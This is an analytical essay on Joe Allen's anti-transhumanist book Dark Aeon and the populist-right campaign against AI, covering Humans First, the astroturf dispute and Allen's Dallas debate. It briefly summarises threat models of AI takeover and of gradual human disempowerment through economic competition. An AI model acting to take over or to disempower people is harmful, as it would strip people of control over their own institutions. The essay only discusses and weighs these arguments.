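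Allen also told The Federalist that the loss of old skills would be "a profound tragedy" even if nobody needed them again. This claim separates him from most secular writers, because it implies that even a perfectly reliable machine would do harm. It needs more support than he gives it. Few people can now weave cloth or navigate by the stars, and hardly anyone thinks this has ruined the world. Reading, raising children and arguing about politics are better examples of skills whose loss would be tragic. Allen's case would be stronger if he said which losses matter and why.

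In one scene in the book, the machines do as their owners wish, but "legacy humans" have lost their jobs or take orders from bots. They watch films made by AI and say "AI-generated prayers to robotic icons", while corporations "hold the real power". Allen has found a real gap in the idea of alignment, since an AI could match its makers' intentions perfectly and leave everyone else powerless. Secular writers worry about this too. Bostrom's later book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), is about what would give life meaning once machines did everything better.

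Allen fully agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares only about the unaligned machine. He imagines it in the essay as "a blind, deformed child etched in silicon" with superb cognitive power, like the Gnostic Demiurge. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to work on superintelligence because nobody knows how to align it. Solving alignment would remove their main reason for the halt but leave most of Allen's in place.

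Despite that difference, Allen has worked with people who hold the secular view. In January 2026 he hosted an episode of *War Room* with Liron Shapira, who runs a debate show about AI extinction. Shapira's *Doom Debates* lists what they covered in half an hour, including how an AI could take over, when AGI might arrive, how to raise a family while expecting doom, and how to start a grassroots campaign for survival. Shapira puts the chance of doom at 50 percent but is otherwise a techno-optimist, while Allen distrusts technology in general. Shapira does not regard alignment as sufficient either, and argues in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity* (2026) that even with aligned superintelligence "the equilibrium is lethal". He fears that people would not survive in that world, while Allen fears mainly for their way of life.

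### Losing influence without a revolt

In the secular argument closest to Allen's, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (*Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025) argue that people could lose control of their civilization through ordinary competition, without any machine rebelling. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. People easily overlook how this dependence protects them because nobody has ever seen a world without it.

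Wages are an example of this protection. Labor has received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. People can buy coffee because someone pays them for useful work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on close human oversight lose to firms that don't, and money stops flowing mainly to workers. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so the early years would look like a success.

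Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave even autocrats a reason to educate them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less. Oil-rich autocracies are a partial precedent, although Norway shows that a country with strong institutions can grow rich on oil and stay democratic. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a belief that destroyed its believers tended to die with them, but machines could keep such a belief going. Each loss of human influence would make the others harder to reverse, as companies used their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

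In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable but no longer control anything. In the harsher one, machines outbid them for land and energy, and people live "like cattle in an industrial farm", fed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Allen uses nearly the same image when he writes of bodies melded to the Machine "like fatted chickens in a factory farm." Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect machines to take over the work, which provides an economic mechanism for what Allen fears will happen to schoolchildren. They also expect that people who avoid AI will have to give up more and more of their social and cultural life.

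Secular arguments differ from Allen's over what would cause a gradual loss of human control to AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps this scenario as a chain of events and classes it as unintentional and the work of many actors. Allen writes of "enemies of humanity" who wage "a covert war on our very nature," but competition could produce the same result without them. A hostile Goodreads reviewer makes a similar point from the left, telling Allen that "the boogeyman is capitalism." Capitalism explains the companies' behavior well, but armies and governments also compete.

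*Gradual Disempowerment* also weakens the case for Allen's remedy of personal refusal, because those who resist AI lose out to those who adopt it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence and finding ways to protect it, but admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan.

Secular scenarios in which humans slowly lose power to AI have a weakness in their timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they all assume technological progress continues uninterrupted during this loss. In the early stages, people would still have votes and property, which they could use to claim a share of the new wealth or slow the change. Allen's complaint about dependence doesn't rely on this assumption, since it starts with the smartphone, but the harm it establishes is much smaller than the end of humanity.

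### Replies to Allen

Transhumanists can answer that enhancement should be a free choice, and that Allen may decline it. Allen told The Federalist that change would not reach everyone at once, and that Silicon Valley was already very different from Kansas. According to the Academy of Ideas, Sam Altman has suggested an "exclusion zone" for people who do not want to merge with machines. Allen regards that as exile "outside the thrust of history." The Amish limit their technology and thrive within an industrial country, but they can do so because that country permits it. An exclusion zone would likewise last only as long as its far more powerful neighbors chose to respect it.

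The relief of suffering is a harder problem for Allen. He lists the treatment of chronic depression among the "more disturbing uses" of electrodes deep in the brain, and asks readers to imagine "using electro-stimulation to make you feel better about the world". The Goodreads reviewer replies that doctors already use electroconvulsive therapy for depression that resists other treatment. Allen's remark would sound callous to a patient whom nothing else has helped. The problem is far larger with superintelligence, which might cure diseases that kill millions every year. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that waiting for those cures is better than extinction. Allen can't give that answer, because he would refuse even an aligned superintelligence. He has to maintain that a life in which people are needed is worth the deaths that such a machine might have prevented.

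That judgment rests on a view of what people are for. "We are meant to do useful work for our neighbors", Allen writes, and "We are meant to be human." For a Christian, "meant" means intended by God. A reader who thinks evolution made people without a purpose need not accept that they ought to stay as they are. Allen could make part of his case without God. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experience they liked, and argued that most would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. If he was right, many unbelievers share Allen's distaste for a comfortable and useless life. But even a widely shared preference would not entitle Allen to overrule the people who would plug in.

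## How the populist right received the book and took up its case

Joe Allen wrote *Dark Aeon* for people who already distrusted Silicon Valley, and they gave it its warmest early praise. Three years later, he told a hard-right crowd in Dallas that the government should intervene in the AI industry, which he had not called for in 2023.

### Endorsements, interviews and reviews

Six people gave Allen's publisher endorsements for the book, and several already belonged to Bannon's circle. Naomi Wolf, a feminist author who moved to the right during the pandemic, and Royce White, a former professional basketball player turned activist, were regular guests on *War Room*. Brian Kennedy chaired a committee of China hawks that Bannon had helped found. The others were James Poulos, who hosted a show for Blaze Media, Patrick Wood, who writes books about a coming "technocracy", and Jennifer Bilek, a writer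 best known for attacking the transgender movement.

Wolf called the book "the first comprehensive critical analysis of the planned post-human future", but Francis Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* preceded it in 2002. Allen also rejects the idea that this future is "planned", saying that no single group directs events. Poulos wrote that Allen has "got receipts", which is generous, since a hostile reader found uncited claims in the book.

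The Christian blogger Bill Muehlenberg, who had written up 22 books on AI and transhumanism the year before, singled out *Dark Aeon* as excellent. "Allen knows his stuff," he wrote. In the same review, he approved of Musk's stance whenever it meant resisting "woke agendas" and hoped Musk would help Trump drain the swamp, although Allen had spent much of a chapter trying to talk conservatives out of their affection for him.

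A LibraryThing reviewer who had received an advance copy from the publisher called Allen "a religious nut" but added that this "does not make him all wrong". The reviewer also deplored much of what Musk plans. The main complaint was that an all-powerful God who disliked transhumanism could stop it without help. That is a poor argument against a Christian, because most Christians believe God leaves people free to do wrong. The reviewer also argued that computers are only very fast calculators, a claim that has held up less well than the book.

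Allen promoted the book on The Federalist's radio program and on Blaze Media in 2023. Jonathan Pageau, an Orthodox Christian icon carver with a large online following, interviewed him in a video named after the book's subtitle, *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* (2025). They discussed the "conservative transhumanist" and Stargate, the huge data center venture that Trump had announced at the White House that January. According to a profile in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *„Dolina Krzemowa buduje cyfrowego Antychrysta”. Kaznodzieja straszy AI* (2026), Allen supported Trump on the border and on cutting bureaucracy, but the influence of Musk, Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel alarmed him. He described Musk as a trickster, almost a Luciferian figure, who charms people with patriotism.

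None of this shows how many people the book persuaded. Endorsers write at publishers' request, and Allen appeared for years on *War Room*, a daily show with a large audience, so many people who knew his views had probably never read the book. When Salvo recommended his attacks on Musk, for example, it sent readers to two *War Room* broadcasts.

### From *War Room* to Humans First

By May 2025 Allen was summing up his beliefs as "Humans First", according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. He wanted to bring *War Room* viewers together with disaffected liberals. He thought the "doomers", his word for people who expect AI to kill everyone, were exaggerating, but that their warnings could support a social movement. That summer he began talks with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had organized the one-sentence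 extinction warning of 2023. In the fall Bannon told ABC News that he wanted Allen to visit every church that asked for him, as well as MAGA and Tea Party meetings.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded another AI-safety nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, was also recruiting. Allen told Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, that Tegmark had invited him to a trial meeting in Manhattan and then to a larger one in New Orleans in January 2026. About 90 people came, among them church leaders, union representatives, progressives and MAGA commentators. Tegmark's institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Allen was surprised by how fast the group agreed on positions such as denying AI legal personhood and not letting it control lethal weapons alone. Even the least popular position had the support of 94 percent of those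 present.

The result was the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories include Bannon as well as the head of the American Federation of Teachers and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The preamble condemns a "race to replace" people in their work and relationships, and adds that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity. This is close to Allen's "Greater Replacement" without the borrowed conspiracy theory, though the resemblance doesn't show that the drafters took the idea from him. Allen told the meeting that nobody could engineer a pro-human movement and that "the only thing you can do is inspire it."

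Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, were already engineering one. That same month they incorporated in California what became Humans First. The group's first post, at the end of February, linked to a TIME feature. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) described nearly 200 Virginians of both parties who had gathered in a Richmond church to fight data centers, and it also profiled Allen. According to Spitfire News's summary of the feature, he had left *War Room* after five years to help start Humans First. His title there was senior fellow.

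Humans First held nine town halls in its first month, four of them in Florida. There it campaigned for Governor Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights", which would bar children from opening accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's consent. The state senate passed the bill, but the house speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to hold a vote. Amy Kremer led a delegation to his office to demand one. Kremer, an early Tea Party organizer and a co-founder of Women for Trump, had helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she took no part in the attack.

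The organizers on the left had equally partisan pasts. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine, had helped stage events for Kamala Harris, and Jeremy Ornstein came from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. Both spoke at a Manhattan church in late March to close to 75 people, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Allen sat in the back corner and didn't speak. The organizers asked politicians to refuse money from eleven large AI companies and their main investors.

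### The "astroturf" charge

During that meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, shared an essay attacking the group, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. His post drew more than 21 million views, and Musk called the essay "troubling". Its author, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, argued that Humans First was "astroturf", a paid campaign posing as a grassroots one. He traced it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much of the research on AI safety. He wrote that these donors were Bay Area progressives whom conservatives distrust, so they had recruited Allen as cover for a plan to censor AI.

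Schachtel is right about where the group came from. Ornstein told NBC News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated Humans First and given it a loan, to be repaid from later donations. By late summer the group had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not tell Transformer how large it was. Between November 2022 and early 2024, the center had received more than $10.5 million from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, whose main backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Schachtel puts the total at over $12 million. Transformer and Schachtel both have a stake in the quarrel, since Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, a group on the opposing side.

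Rob Crilly's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (Washington Examiner, 2026) said that the group's early funding came from Moskovitz's foundation. The known facts show only that the foundation paid the center and the center lent to Humans First, which is indirect help at most. Kremer answered that Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years and that "we have not taken any money from him." That could be literally true, but it doesn't explain where the money for the loan came from. Humans First did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders.

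The claim that donors planted the movement's ideas is much weaker. Allen had attacked transhumanism on air since 2021, long before he met anyone from the center. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," he told NBC News. Schachtel concedes that Bannon and Glenn Beck, the conservative broadcaster, may hold their views sincerely, and says the organizers "harvested" those views. But recruiting people who already agree with you is ordinary politics. Schachtel's evidence of a censorship plan is even weaker, because he relies mostly on what he expects safety rules to become. The group's public demands concerned campaign money and children's chatbots.

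Transformer's reporter also tested the charge at a July protest against a data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey. More than 30 people stood in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Few of those interviewed knew much about Humans First beyond its name, and the local organizer, Renee Spaziani, had learned only that day about Kremer's part in January 6. These protesters had found the national group through its publicity and used it in a fight they had already begun. This crowd seems unlikely to have been fake, though other protests may have been different.

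The accusation still damaged Humans First, which in April dropped its nonpartisan form and became a conservative group with Kremer as chair. She said that left and right "operate in completely different ways" and that official ties made each side's supporters suspicious. Transformer concluded that criticism from Trump's allies had played a significant part in the change. Allen left over the split. He said he was willing to pursue nonpartisanship even if it was "a pipe dream."

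The change didn't satisfy the critics. In July, Curtis (2026) repeated the charge in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, on the conservative site Townhall. By then Kremer's staff included several Trump campaign veterans.

### A divided right

Humans First grew after Allen left. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. In July the group staged 142 demonstrations against data centers, according to *The newest bipartisan issue* (Weisberger, 2026). One was in Hernando County, Florida, which had already stopped taking data center applications for a year. Weisberger reports that Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor backed by more than $5 million from a pro-AI political fund,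 was losing Republican voters over the issue.

Most of these voters' reasons have little to do with *Dark Aeon*. Mickle (2026) interviewed Bart and Amy Snyder for *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*. The Snyders, Indiana farmers and "hard-core Republicans", learned that a data center would be built 300 yards from their home and use more than four million gallons of water a day. They sued, and campaigned against three county officials who had backed it. Kremer's reasons are closer to Allen's but narrower. She talks about chatbots that manipulate children and billionaires who silenced conservatives, and neither concern requires a view on mind uploading.

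Other conservatives separately raised religious objections. At the September 2025 National Conservatism Conference, a yearly gathering of the nationalist right, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called AI developers "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He told Palantir's chief technology officer that the industry shared almost nothing with national conservatism. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) listed attacks on the "techno right" by Senator Josh Hawley and others as its first takeaway.

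Trump has mostly taken the industry's side. His spokesman told Mickle that the policy was to keep America dominant in AI for the sake of national security and the economy. That is a serious reason, because a country that slows down alone can't be sure a rival will follow, and may leave that rival with the most powerful systems. But Trump hasn't dismissed every complaint. His administration proposed protecting children in its framework for AI legislation, and in March he proclaimed that technology companies must pay the full cost of the power their data centers need. By late summer Sacks had moved to an advisory role, and the administration had put export controls on models it considered dangerous.

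Trump has been blunter about data centers themselves. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Trump Says You're a Rube If You Don't Want a Data Center* that Trump wrote in a post that their opponents want to be "backwards and poor", and that he defended them again in August while members of his own party warned of a backlash. Allen voted for Trump but told Spitfire News that AI was not the reason. In March Allen spoke at First Baptist Dallas, whose pastor, Robert Jeffress, is a longtime Trump ally, and said that Trump had three years to make the right decision on AI and that his whole legacy would depend on it.

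### The Dallas debate

On September 9, 2026, Allen debated Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, at a Dallas event for the new right. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, thought Allen dominated and that Lonsdale seemed surprised to be on the defensive.

Allen began with immigration, which his audience already opposed. He called a data center an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" and said these immigrants had "already broken out and invaded other companies." He then spoke of children "deranged" by technology, tech companies taking over schools, and relationships becoming more synthetic. He also complained that billionaires made the decisions without consulting people like him, then called those people "reactionary rubes" when they revolted.

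The comparison with immigrants conveys how AI might undercut wages, since both arguments concern new competition for work, but it is otherwise a bad comparison. Immigrants are people with families and their own reasons for coming, whereas a company that installs AI agents owns or rents them and can switch them off. The metaphor also shifts blame from the billionaire owners Allen complains about to the newcomers, and it treats real immigrants as invaders. "Greater Replacement" has the same fault, and Allen was still using that kind of language three years after the book came out.

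Lonsdale answered that AI belongs to an American tradition of growth through new technology: "We have Kitty Hawk, we have 747s, we built the railroads." His argument deserves more weight than the crowd seems to have given it. Each of those inventions frightened people and ruined some businesses, but most Americans ended up richer. A country that had kept using horses to protect stable hands' jobs would have been poorer and weaker. Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, predicts that AI will likewise create jobs and make living more affordable.

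Lonsdale's examples also help the other side, though. Federal regulators must certify the design of a 747 before it can carry passengers, which is roughly what the Humans First letter asks for with AI models. Lonsdale could reply that the Wright brothers flew in 1903 and federal licensing came only in the 1920s, after people had learned what aircraft were for. Whether regulators can wait as long with AI depends on how bad the first big accident would be, which is the question in the secular arguments about AI risk.

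Lonsdale was weaker on his opponents' motives. He compared their complaints to "Black Lives Matter hysteria" and blamed "psyops from China". Allen pointed out that the China claim rested partly on a report on X about 200 accounts that few people had seen. In June, leading House Republicans had asked for an investigation of the same suspicion, a request that a columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called "outlandish and unsubstantiated". China may well be pleased by American protests, and some accounts may be fake, but neither possibility has any bearing on whether the Snyders' pond will dry up.

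### From refusal to the state

Allen told the Dallas crowd that the only solution was the intervention of "big daddy gummint". He was joking, but he had been making the same case seriously for months. In April, *Can AI Companies Be Trusted to Self-Regulate?* (2026), an online debate, listed him as the speaker for the motion that "we need government interference to protect public interest." In 2023, by contrast, he had expected consumers to settle most of these questions by what they bought, and his 55-point plan was a guide for individuals on how to hold out.

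The new position fits his argument about competition better than the old one did, because a rule that binds every company removes the competitive pressure on all of them at once. It also fits the populist right, where voters who want secure borders already ask the state to stop something the market would supply.

But official approval of AI models is hard to reconcile with Allen's distrust of government. In the book he imagined officials using the specter of deadly AI to clamp down on freedom, and official approval would give some of that power to Trump and then to whoever succeeds him. Many of Allen's allies share his doubt. Pew found that 61 percent of Republicans lack confidence in the government's ability to control AI, according to Rzeczpospolita. Florida's bill raises the problem on a small scale. To keep children off companion chatbots, a company may have to check every user's age,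 and Spitfire News warned that adults could end up uploading identity documents. At the Manhattan town hall, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked if they feared mass surveillance. Allen, who had fought vaccine passports, apparently dismissed the backlash against age checks as "bullshit".
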